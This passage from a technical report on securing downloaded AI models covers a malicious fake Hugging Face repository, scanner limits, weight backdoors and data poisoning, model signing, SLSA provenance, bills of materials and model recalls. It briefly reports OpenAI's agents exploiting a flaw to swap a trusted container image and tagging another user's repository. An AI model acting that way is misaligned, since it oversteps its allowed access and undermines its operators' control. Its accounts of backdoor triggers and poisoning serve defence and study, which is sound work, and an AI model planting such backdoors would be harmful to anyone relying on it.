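A less technical attack imitated a legitimate model. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). In May, an imitation published under the account name Open-OSS reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is the original report.

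The fake page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script first printed fake training output, then called a function. The function's name suggested that it checked the files' integrity, but it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change it without changing the repository.

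On Windows, the command led to an infostealer, a program that collects credentials and sends them to an attacker. It tried to gain administrator rights and avoid Microsoft's antivirus software. It then collected passwords and login cookies from browsers, data from Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and keys for remote servers. It also took screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the command failed silently.

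HiddenLayer identified the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. By then it had received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer first said the download count was "likely" inflated, and later said both counts "almost certainly" were. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that left them had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer published neither a similar analysis of the downloads, which averaged nearly four a second, nor a count of infected computers. The number of victims is therefore unknown, but it is probably far below 244,000.

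The campaign lasted longer than 18 hours. Six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, contained nearly the same script, which fetched its command from the same address. The fake filter was therefore found almost two weeks after the campaign's first known upload.

Safetensors would not have prevented this attack, because users ran the script themselves. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran it on Windows to treat the whole machine as compromised and rebuild it. It also advises them to replace every credential stored on the machine, including login cookies, which can let a thief into an account without a password or a second login step.

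### What scanners catch and miss

Scanners inspect model files without loading them. In 2025 Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Its pickle scanner relies on lists of safe and dangerous functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists can never be complete.

Such lists also raise many false alarms. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle files that Hugging Face had scanned, of which it had labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, an object-detection model, that legitimately used a function attackers also use. The "unsafe" label may still be right for other files, because the study covered popular repositories and the hub removes malicious ones when it learns of them. But if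 about a third of scanned files carry a warning, users will probably start to ignore the warnings.

The team then tested three scanners on 706 harmless files and nine attacks. Two of the attacks were new and misused a Python table that maps numeric codes to functions.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged, of those scanned | The two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | Missed both |
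| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 97.5% | 25.4% | Flagged both |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | Could not scan either |

None of the scanners could examine the other seven attacks, which packaged the pickle instructions in ways that a machine-learning library would unpack but the scanners did not.

DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, uses the library's normal loading process to find the instructions, then simulates the dangerous ones without running them. It uses a language model to infer the file's purpose from the relevant steps. In a larger test, DITTO found all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of 959 harmless ones. On the 9,544 pickle files in the survey, that rate would produce about 67 false alarms, compared with about 2,400 for PickleScan.

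This is a large improvement, but the researchers built the test themselves and included attacks they had discovered. Even for attacks of the same kinds, finding all 92 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3 percent. A language model that reads text from a suspect file might also be manipulated by whoever wrote the file.

DITTO scans only pickle files, so it would miss a poisoned template. Düzgün looked for poisoned templates in all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

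That rate is a minimum, because a scanner finds only what its author knew to look for. One of the hidden Windows programs was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. Hugging Face's scanners also gave no warning about a second model from the agent that had leaked its own keys, even though the model contained no weights.

### Backdoors in the weights

A model can also contain a backdoor without any malicious code. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a request mentions a certain company, and then add a security flaw. The backdoor is spread across the same weights that produce the model's normal answers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect it.

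Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years.

An attacker may not need much access to create a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, and was intended to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

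The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

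The result also held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more useful backdoor might need more examples. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

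Most of these obstacles disappear, though, when the model comes from a stranger. The stranger can fine-tune a published model on as many poisoned examples as they like, check that the trigger works and upload the result, without anyone filtering the data or applying safety training afterwards.

### Finding a hidden trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts to each (The Hacker News, 2026). It needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a provider's service.

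*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, and found a working trigger in most but not all of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in its July investigation.

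Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 21 percent. Backdoored models are probably rare, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate could flag many more clean models than backdoored ones.

The scanner may also fail if the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase, because it can only rank phrases that appear in the text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor. However, the paper tested only the first step of Microsoft's scanner, and it proposes a competing method.

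*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but these were all in two small models. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method. Their weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked the trigger first overall.

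It may be easier to notice a backdoor when it activates than to find its trigger in advance. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper describes monitors that read a model's internal activity while it runs and can detect almost perfectly when a backdoored test model is about to misbehave. The monitors might not work on a different kind of model, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade them.

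The broadest comparison so far, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, tested a range of methods against different attacks, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal what the backdoor was. A responder might therefore have good reason to withdraw a model without knowing which of its past answers the backdoor had affected.

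## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A backdoor hidden in a model's weights is hard to find, but anyone who has the original file's digest can check whether a copy differs from the original. A signature shows who vouches for the file, a transparency log records the signing publicly, and an attestation adds a statement about the file, such as how its publisher made it.

### From a digest to an attestation

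SHA-256, the most common digest function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. Two companies can therefore check that they have the same 20-gigabyte file by comparing their digests.

Checking a file's hash against an expected digest is only as reliable as the source of that digest. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually also replace the digest listed next to it.

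A digital signature solves most of this problem. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key was used to sign that digest. Users have to get the public key once through a channel the attacker doesn't control, and can then use it to check every later release.

Someone who steals a publisher's private key can make signatures as valid as the publisher's own, and the publisher may never see them. A transparency log is a public list of signing events that allows new entries but no changes or deletions. If users accept only signatures that appear in the log, the thief has to leave a public record. This helps only if the publisher monitors the log for signatures it didn't make.

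An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes integrity claims (a model has a certain digest), provenance claims (it came from a certain process and inputs) and property claims (for example, it achieved a certain test score). In each case, the signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to stop trusting whoever signed it.

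### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A model consists of several files that have to fit together. If a publisher signs each file separately, users can end up with a mixture of files from different releases, all validly signed, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole set with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works with any type of model file. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

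1. Hash every file. The publisher's software computes a digest for each file, and can split very large files into pieces to save time.
2. Write the manifest, a list of every file's path and digest.
3. Sign the manifest. Because the signature covers the list of digests, it protects all the files on it.
4. Publish the bundle. This is one small file with the manifest, the signature and whatever users need to check it, such as a certificate. The model's own files stay as they are.
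5. Verify. The user's software checks the signature, computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

Published descriptions of the manifest's layout differ. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the reference software, gives the subjects of the signed statement as pairs of file paths and digests. ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a discussion among the project's contributors, gives the subject as a single root digest for the whole model. In *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a tutorial that follows the code, the verifier checks both a file list and an overall digest. Either layout can protect the same files, but a company that writes its own verifier should test it on real signatures and on altered models, because a verifier that looks for the list in the wrong place might find nothing to compare and report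 success.

CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it, because someone could alter the files in between. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing the 372-gigabyte model that Hugging Face used in its July investigation would take about three minutes. That is a minor delay when one server starts, but a team that restarts hundreds of servers during an incident should allow for it.

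### Sigstore identities and ordinary keys

A publisher can sign a model with a key it stores itself or with Sigstore, a free signing service for software. A Sigstore user logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a certificate that links the signature to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, which lets users verify the model after the certificate expires. An automated process can also sign models this way, under its own name.

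| | Ordinary key | Sigstore identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has to know | The publisher's public key | The publisher's account or process, and the login provider that confirms it |
| What an attacker has to obtain | The private key, which may work for years | Control of the account or process while signing |
| Public record of signing | None by default | An entry in the log |
| Signing without an outside service | Possible | Impossible with the public service |

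Sigstore is the better default for most publishers because they don't have to protect a key for years. But anyone who takes over a publisher's account can sign as that publisher, and the public log shows which account signed. A company that wants to keep its signing private can run its own Sigstore service or use a key stored in a hardware device.

Users must decide whose signature they expect, because a program that accepts any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. Sigstore's guide says verification has no sensible default, so the user has to supply either a public key or an identity and its login provider.

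### Tests on a model with four weight files

Suppose a developer, Example Labs, releases a model with four weight files of 5 gigabytes each, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a prompt template. It signs a manifest of all seven files with its official Sigstore account. A customer knows which account to expect and keeps its own list of approved versions.

| What the customer downloads | Signature valid | Signer is Example Labs | Listed files match | No unlisted files | Version approved |
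|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current release | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The release with one byte changed in the third weight file | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The release with an eighth file added | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Last year's release, which has a known flaw | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A look-alike model signed by an impostor | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

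The changed byte is the easiest case, because the third file's digest no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. The attacker could put the new digest in the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature.

Whether the added file makes verification fail depends on the verifier. Sigstore's software compares the complete manifest with a new one made from the files on disk and treats any mismatch as a loss of integrity, but by default it ignores Git's own files. Some verifiers may check only the files they are about to use, which CoSAI considers an advantage when a repository contains the same model in several formats. Such a verifier would pass the model despite the added file, which could be code that loads the model. Checking just those files is safe only if the program that loads the model can't open anything the verifier hasn't checked.

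Last year's release still passes the signature check even though it is out of date, because Example Labs signed it and the files are intact. The log shows when it was signed but not whether a newer version exists or why the developer replaced the old one. An attacker who controls a download mirror could therefore offer the flawed release, and only the customer's own list would stop it.

The impostor's model has a valid signature, matching files and a genuine log entry, but it fails the identity check because the customer knew which account to expect. If the customer had copied the account name from the impostor's page, the model would have passed that check too. The fake OpenAI privacy filter of May 2026 could have carried a valid signature from the account that uploaded it.

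A signed model may still contain a backdoor. If Example Labs unknowingly trained its model on poisoned data, or an employee altered the weights before signing, the model would still pass all five checks. CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training as well as at publication. This would expose a change made between the two, but not poisoned training data.

### What SLSA's build levels require

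An OMS signature doesn't show how a model was made. According to ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a provenance attestation does that, and an AI bill of materials lists the model's components and training datasets. The publisher should keep any attestations it adds later outside the signed list of files, because adding them to the list would invalidate the original signature.

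SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known standard for provenance. It grades how far users can rely on the records of a build service, which turns source code into the package users install.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build took place | Mistakes, but not forgery |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | Outsiders who publish an impostor package, because they can't get a record that names the real source |
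| 3 | Isolation of builds from each other, and signing credentials that no build can reach | One build tampering with another or forging its record |

These levels are mainly for ordinary software, which a build service can produce in minutes. Sigstore's guide mentions a separate project that generates SLSA records for models on GitHub or Google Cloud. Training a large model can take weeks on a developer's own machines, so a record from a shared build service will often cover only the final packaging.

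### The May 2026 package attack

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. The packages belong to TanStack, a group that makes tools for web developers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published the malicious versions in six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral and the automation company UiPath. The security company Wiz, cited by SANS Internet Storm Center, found that the code for stealing credentials did not work in the Mistral and UiPath versions.

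The SANS Internet Storm Center repeated reports from three security companies that the malicious TanStack packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA (2026) analyzed the attack and confirmed that the attestations were valid, but said that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

The attackers got their code into a cache that TanStack's release process shared with less trusted jobs. When the release process next ran, it loaded the code, which took the temporary credential for signing and publishing packages. The attackers didn't need to steal a developer's password or forge a provenance record.

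The attestations correctly recorded that a GitHub-hosted machine had built the packages from TanStack's repository with its usual release process. They did not show whether TanStack's developers had intended everything that ran, or whether the cache was clean. A draft of SLSA's specification says that the provenance record doesn't directly capture exchanges with a build cache, and that users have to judge these from the identity of the build service. A user who required the expected repository, service and process would still have accepted the malicious packages.

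A Level 3 service has to prevent one build from planting files in another's cache and keep its signing credentials out of every build's reach. The attack depended on both protections being absent. SLSA has an interest in defending its stricter level, but the requirements are specific enough that its correction is convincing. The phrase "valid Level 3 attestations" was wrong about the level, and many users probably assumed "valid" meant more than it did.

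Level 3 shows that the service faithfully built the package from the source code, but it doesn't show that the source code was harmless. Developers who use GitHub's route to Level 3 have to run a shared release process instead of writing their own, so users end up trusting whoever controls that shared process.

The failed release runs could also have exposed the attack. Both runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's tests caught a problem after the packages were out. SLSA suggests an alert for any package that comes from a failed run, which would have detected the attack within minutes. All 84 versions were published in six minutes, so the alert might not have prevented many of them, but it would have shortened the time they stayed available.

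A company that watched the transparency log only for unfamiliar signers would probably have missed the attack, because TanStack's usual process had signed everything. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, which build the same package from the same source on separate machines. The poisoned cache would not have affected them, so their packages would have differed from the malicious ones.

### Why references should use digests

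OpenAI's agents attacked a cache in much the same way. Starting on 9 July, they exploited an unknown flaw to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory with their own, under the same name. The original image came from CyberGym, another security benchmark. OpenAI confirmed the substitution.

A name only points to a file, and whoever controls the name can point it to a different file. In the same incident, an agent with exposed credentials added a new tag, a readable name for one particular image, to a repository belonging to a user of another service. If a machine requests an image by digest instead, it can compute the digest of whatever arrives and refuse anything that doesn't match. A compromised cache could still fail to deliver the image, but it couldn't substitute another one undetected.

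The same applies to models. A program that requests a model by name usually gets the latest version, which the publisher can change at any time. When the account altered its models' templates on 26 November 2026, the change could not have affected a company that had tested an earlier version and would load only files whose digests matched that version.

Digests have two practical drawbacks. A program that accepts only one digest won't receive security fixes until someone approves a new digest. The first digest also has to come from a trustworthy source. If OpenAI's staff had recorded the digest of the cached CyberGym image after the substitution, every later check would have accepted the agents' version.

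### Checking a compressed copy

A developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed GGUF copies that many people run. Whoever made a copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't link the copy to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that someone who planted a backdoor while converting the model could sign the result "just as validly".

A stronger check is to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare digests. This works well for ordinary software. In tests, the Debian project, which makes a widely used version of Linux, can reproduce more than 96 percent of its packages exactly.

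Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything a third party would need to repeat the conversion under the researchers' rules. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a full record of the software and settings used for the conversion. The GGUF format has no standard field for this information.

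Processors and compilers round numbers slightly differently, so converting the same weights on different computers can produce different results. When Liu and Tsai tried this on two ordinary computers, the output differed in three of the four formats they tested. Changing one compiler setting made all four match, with no measurable loss of quality in a test on one model.

The zero therefore reflects missing records. Four repositories lacked two details but published their other inputs. Liu and Tsai supplied those details and tried to rebuild eight files, seven of which matched exactly on one type of processor. Someone willing to guess the settings could rebuild at least three of the 198 main files. Publishers could make many more copies checkable by recording a little more information.

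Accepting a near match would be riskier than requiring an exact one, because harmless rounding differences could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights, or roughly 3 million in the model tested. A targeted change escaped the statistical test entirely. Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful, and a faithful copy can still contain a backdoor from the original weights.

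### How many models have signatures

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter, having signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own model hub, since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to offer signed models at scale, though an NVIDIA employee helped edit its paper. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing format, reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping its use.

Sigstore designed its software so that a hub could check each signature on upload and display the result, but hubs have to adopt it. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle did not indicate whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had meant to release. The reference software was still labelled alpha in October 2025, six months after the release of version 1.0.

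There seems to be no recent public figure for the share of models that developers sign. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three software registries, but it predates OMS, so its results are weak evidence of current practice.

The share of models that are signed is probably small. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6 percent named the model they were based on, and 7.1 percent named their training datasets. Some models have no base model to name, but every trained model has training data. These fields are also unsigned, so publishers can enter anything. If so few publishers fill in these optional fields, even fewer are likely to set up signing.

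An organisation can record its own digests when it first downloads an unsigned model. These will reveal any later change, but they won't show whether the model was genuine when it was downloaded.

### Proving integrity after an intrusion

After an intrusion, customers may ask whether anyone altered the organisation's models. The organisation can answer with proof if it recorded the files' digests beforehand somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, or if the publisher signed the files. It computes the digests again, and a match proves that each file is now identical to the one recorded or signed. A match doesn't rule out that an intruder replaced a file for an hour and then put the original back.

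Without earlier digests or signatures, investigators can only search for signs of tampering. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was affected by the TanStack attack. The security company Mandiant began searching Grafana's logs on 1 June, three weeks after the attack, and found "no evidence of code tampering" in the production code that reaches users. This finding makes tampering less likely but doesn't rule it out.

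Suppose investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that an intruder altered a model, and their logs would reveal an alteration 60 percent of the time. If they search the logs and find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If the file's digest matches one recorded before the intrusion, the chance that the current file is altered falls to practically zero, and the check takes minutes.

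Reports often contain both confirmed findings and statements that no evidence was found, and readers should distinguish between them. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had replaced the CyberGym image, but said only that it had found no evidence of any other workload running the replacement. Public statements should be worded just as carefully, because customers may take "we found no evidence of tampering" to mean "nobody tampered with it".

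If researchers discover a backdoor in a signed model, a responder can still use the model's digests to search every machine and find all the exact copies, including renamed ones. Compressed or fine-tuned versions have different digests, so the responder can find those only if someone recorded which model they came from.

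## Admitting, tracking and recalling downloaded models

If any employee can download any model, the organisation won't know which copies it has when a publisher announces a problem. It can avoid this by treating each model like a new supplier, so that somebody requests it, other people check it, and it goes on a list before anyone uses it.

### From request to running service

Suppose an insurer wants a model that summarises claims. An engineer proposes version 2.1 of a model from Example Labs, the fictional developer from the signing example. The insurer takes the model through nine steps.

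| Step | Owner | What the owner does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Claims team | States the purpose, the data the model will read and the tools it will control | A model that nobody is responsible for |
| Pin | Platform engineer | Chooses one fixed version, by digest | The publisher changing the files later |
| Isolate | Platform engineer | Downloads it to a machine without credentials or access to other systems | Malicious code spreading |
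| Verify | Security engineer | Checks the signature, the signer and every file's digest | An altered or impostor copy |
| Scan | Security engineer | Looks for code in the weights, configuration and prompt template | Code that runs on loading; hidden instructions |
| Test | Claims team and security engineer | Runs ordinary and hostile inputs | Bad summaries; a model that planted text easily hijacks |
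| Record | Platform engineer | Enters the digests, source, parent model and owner in the internal registry | Copies that nobody can find in a recall |
| Sign | Head of security | Signs the list of files with the insurer's own key | Someone slipping an unchecked model into the registry |
| Enforce | Platform engineer | Sets the servers to load only approved digests | Staff or intruders running something else |

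The internal registry is the insurer's own store of approved models, and its servers load models from there instead of from a public hub.

An engineer has to isolate a downloaded model before scanning and testing it because some model files run code as soon as a program loads them. The machine needs internet access to fetch the files, but the engineer should disconnect it before anyone opens them. SANS also recommends keeping untrusted models away from credentials and production systems during evaluation.

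The insurer adds its own signature to show that its staff completed the checks. The engineer who wants the model shouldn't hold the signing key, because they could then skip a check to meet a tight deadline.

Before loading a model, the servers compute a digest of its complete set of files and refuse to load it if the digest isn't on the approved list. If they checked only the weights, they would accept an altered prompt template. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tightened its clusters' admission controls, which decide what may run there, and a company can apply the same idea to models. The company should first run the rule for a couple of weeks in a mode that only logs violations, because enforcing it immediately would block every legitimate model that nobody had registered.

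The rule doesn't cover a model on an employee's laptop. The insurer can block model hubs on its network, but staff will probably find a way around the block if approval takes a month. A one-week approval for use with harmless data would make bypassing the block less tempting.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The insurer can store its registry entries in this form so other companies' tools can read them. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two most common formats. Both have fields for models, datasets, licences, provenance and lineage (the record of what a model or dataset derives from).

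The most detailed official guidance on contents came out in May 2026 from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which represents the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries. It lists 50 items in seven groups. For each model, they include:

- its name, identifier, version, date and producer;
- a digest and the function that produced it;
- its licence, architecture and training methods;
- a description of its abilities, limits and lineage.

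The dataset items include a digest and the data's origin, sensitivity and licence. Other groups cover the whole system, its infrastructure, security controls and performance, and the AIBOM itself.

The G7 list has two weaknesses for recalls. Lineage is part of the model's description, so a supplier could name the parent model in free text that software can't search reliably. The digest may cover the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so two companies could follow the guidance and record digests that don't match for the same model. The insurer should keep the digest of every file and give the parent's digest its own field.

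CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, sets a baseline for all software. It lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, which could include a model's weights. An ordinary SBOM may therefore omit a file that someone has tampered with.

CISA also asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. This helps a buyer because a supplier might disclose withheld information under a confidentiality agreement, but can't disclose what it doesn't know.

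### What is usually missing

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool fills in each AIBOM with whatever it can find in the model's repository and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 68.7.

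Every AIBOM had a name and a version, but only 73 percent had a licence and 39 percent listed any datasets. Almost all had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. The score measures whether fields are filled in, not whether their contents are true, so even a high score is weak evidence about a model.

Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the most widely used models often have the least complete records. Other developers can't supply this information because they built on someone else's dataset and don't know how it was collected or filtered.

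Even a complete AIBOM describes only a system's components. It can't show what an agent is doing at a given moment or which outside tools it has connected to since it started.

### How copies drop out of the record

The insurer's engineers don't run the original model. They make four models from it:

- a compressed copy of the original, for general use;
- a version fine-tuned on old claims;
- a compressed copy of the fine-tuned version;
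- a small classifier that they train on the fine-tuned version's answers.

If Example Labs recalls version 2.1, a search for the original's digest will miss all four, because each has a digest of its own.

The software that compresses or trains a model should link the new model to its original by automatically writing the original's digest into the registry, since people in a hurry will forget. A model merged from several others needs the digest of each one. The classifier's entry needs the original's digest too, even though the classifier contains none of the original's weights, because it may have learned bad behaviour from the original's answers. The G7 guidance counts training on another model's answers as part of a model's lineage.

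Models that someone else has already modified are harder to trace. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. The true number is probably higher, because fewer than a third of the models on the hub name a base model. Friedman and Leiserson add that a model's lineage can be hard to define after heavy retraining or merging.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record for each compressed copy. The record would contain digests of the original, the copy and the conversion program. It would also list the rounding error in each layer, so that users could reject a copy with unusually large errors. The digests would be very useful in a recall. The error limits are a less convincing defence, because Liu and Tsai found that a targeted change could escape a statistical test. The proposal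 is one company's draft, not a standard, and it expires on 2 October 2026.

### A worked recall

At 09:00 on a Tuesday, Example Labs announces that an intruder took over its account, replaced one weight file in version 2.1 and signed the result. The altered version was online for six days. Example Labs publishes the digests of the genuine and altered files.

The insurer first compares digests, because version 2.1 existed in both a genuine and an altered form and a search by name would not show which one it has. If it had the genuine file, the recall would be over within minutes, but its file's digest matches that of the altered one.

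The platform engineer searches the registry for every model with that digest among its ancestors and finds the four derived models. The registry also lists six running services and nine servers with cached copies. She then:

1. removes all five models from the approved list, so that no server can load them again;
2. stops the six services, because a running service has the model in memory and would keep working after someone deleted the file;
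3. moves the cached copies to a store that no server can load from, and keeps one as evidence.

The times in this table are illustrations, not measurements. They assume that the insurer has 40 terabytes of storage, 60 models without recorded parents and 12 teams that each manage their own servers.

| Task | With an inventory | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Find exact copies | 5 minutes | 5.5 hours, hashing 2 gigabytes a second |
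| Find derived models | 5 minutes | 40 hours, at 40 minutes a model |
| Block new starts | 5 minutes | 6 hours, at 30 minutes a team |
| Find and stop running services | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total | 30 minutes | 53.5 hours |

Several people could split the 53.5 hours of work, but the insurer would still need days, and it might miss a derived model whose maker had left the company. It could instead stop all 60 models at once, which would contain the problem sooner but interrupt many unrelated services.

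CISA says a company should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect it if the flawed component isn't in its inventory. That conclusion is safe only if the inventory is complete, so the insurer should still run the 5.5-hour search afterwards, in case someone copied the file without recording it.

The altered model also wrote summaries before the recall. If each summary's log entry includes the digest of the model that wrote it, the insurer can list the affected claims in minutes. Deciding which to review takes longer, because the insurer may not know what the intruder changed. It could start with rejected claims, where a misleading summary would have done the most harm.

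### Vetting the fallback model

Responders have good reason to vet their fallback model especially carefully because it reads stolen credentials and helps decide which events matter. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face advised defenders to have such a model "vetted and ready" in advance. But SANS reports that Hugging Face's team acknowledged it had not yet evaluated its own fallback for hidden behaviour.

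That model was GLM-5.2, which has since been assessed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack from a known flaw. It will therefore probably help with an investigation, though a team should check this with its own samples. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, which matters because attackers can plant instructions in logs. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

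CAISI did not test for backdoors. Its results also may not apply exactly to the copy Hugging Face used, which was compressed to four bits per weight, because CAISI ran an eight-bit copy. To check that compression hadn't damaged the model, CAISI reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. A team can run the same check on its own copy.

Testing can establish fairly well whether a model is good enough, refuses the work or can be hijacked by known attacks, but it can't rule out a hidden trigger, because ordinary inputs rarely contain one and backdoor scanners can miss it.

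The team should therefore limit what a backdoored model could do. The usual precautions of giving analysis agents copied evidence and no network access already keep such a model from leaking data or changing other systems. The team should also have a second model from a different developer analyse the most important events, and a person should settle any disagreement between the two analyses.

With these limits, the main remaining danger is that the model misleads the investigators, for example by dismissing every event that contains a certain phrase. The second model probably would not have the same trigger.

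The approved copy should be stored where an intruder in the main network can't reach it. Downloading 372 gigabytes again over a 100-megabit connection takes more than eight hours, and the hub may be unavailable because it can itself be attacked, as it was in July.

### Country rules and evidence rules

A customer might exclude GLM-5.2 solely because its developer is Chinese. Such a rule has a precedent in hardware. Friedman and Leiserson note that Congress required US government contractors to certify that they don't use components from three Chinese companies. The customer could instead judge each model by evidence about its files and behaviour, wherever its developer is based.

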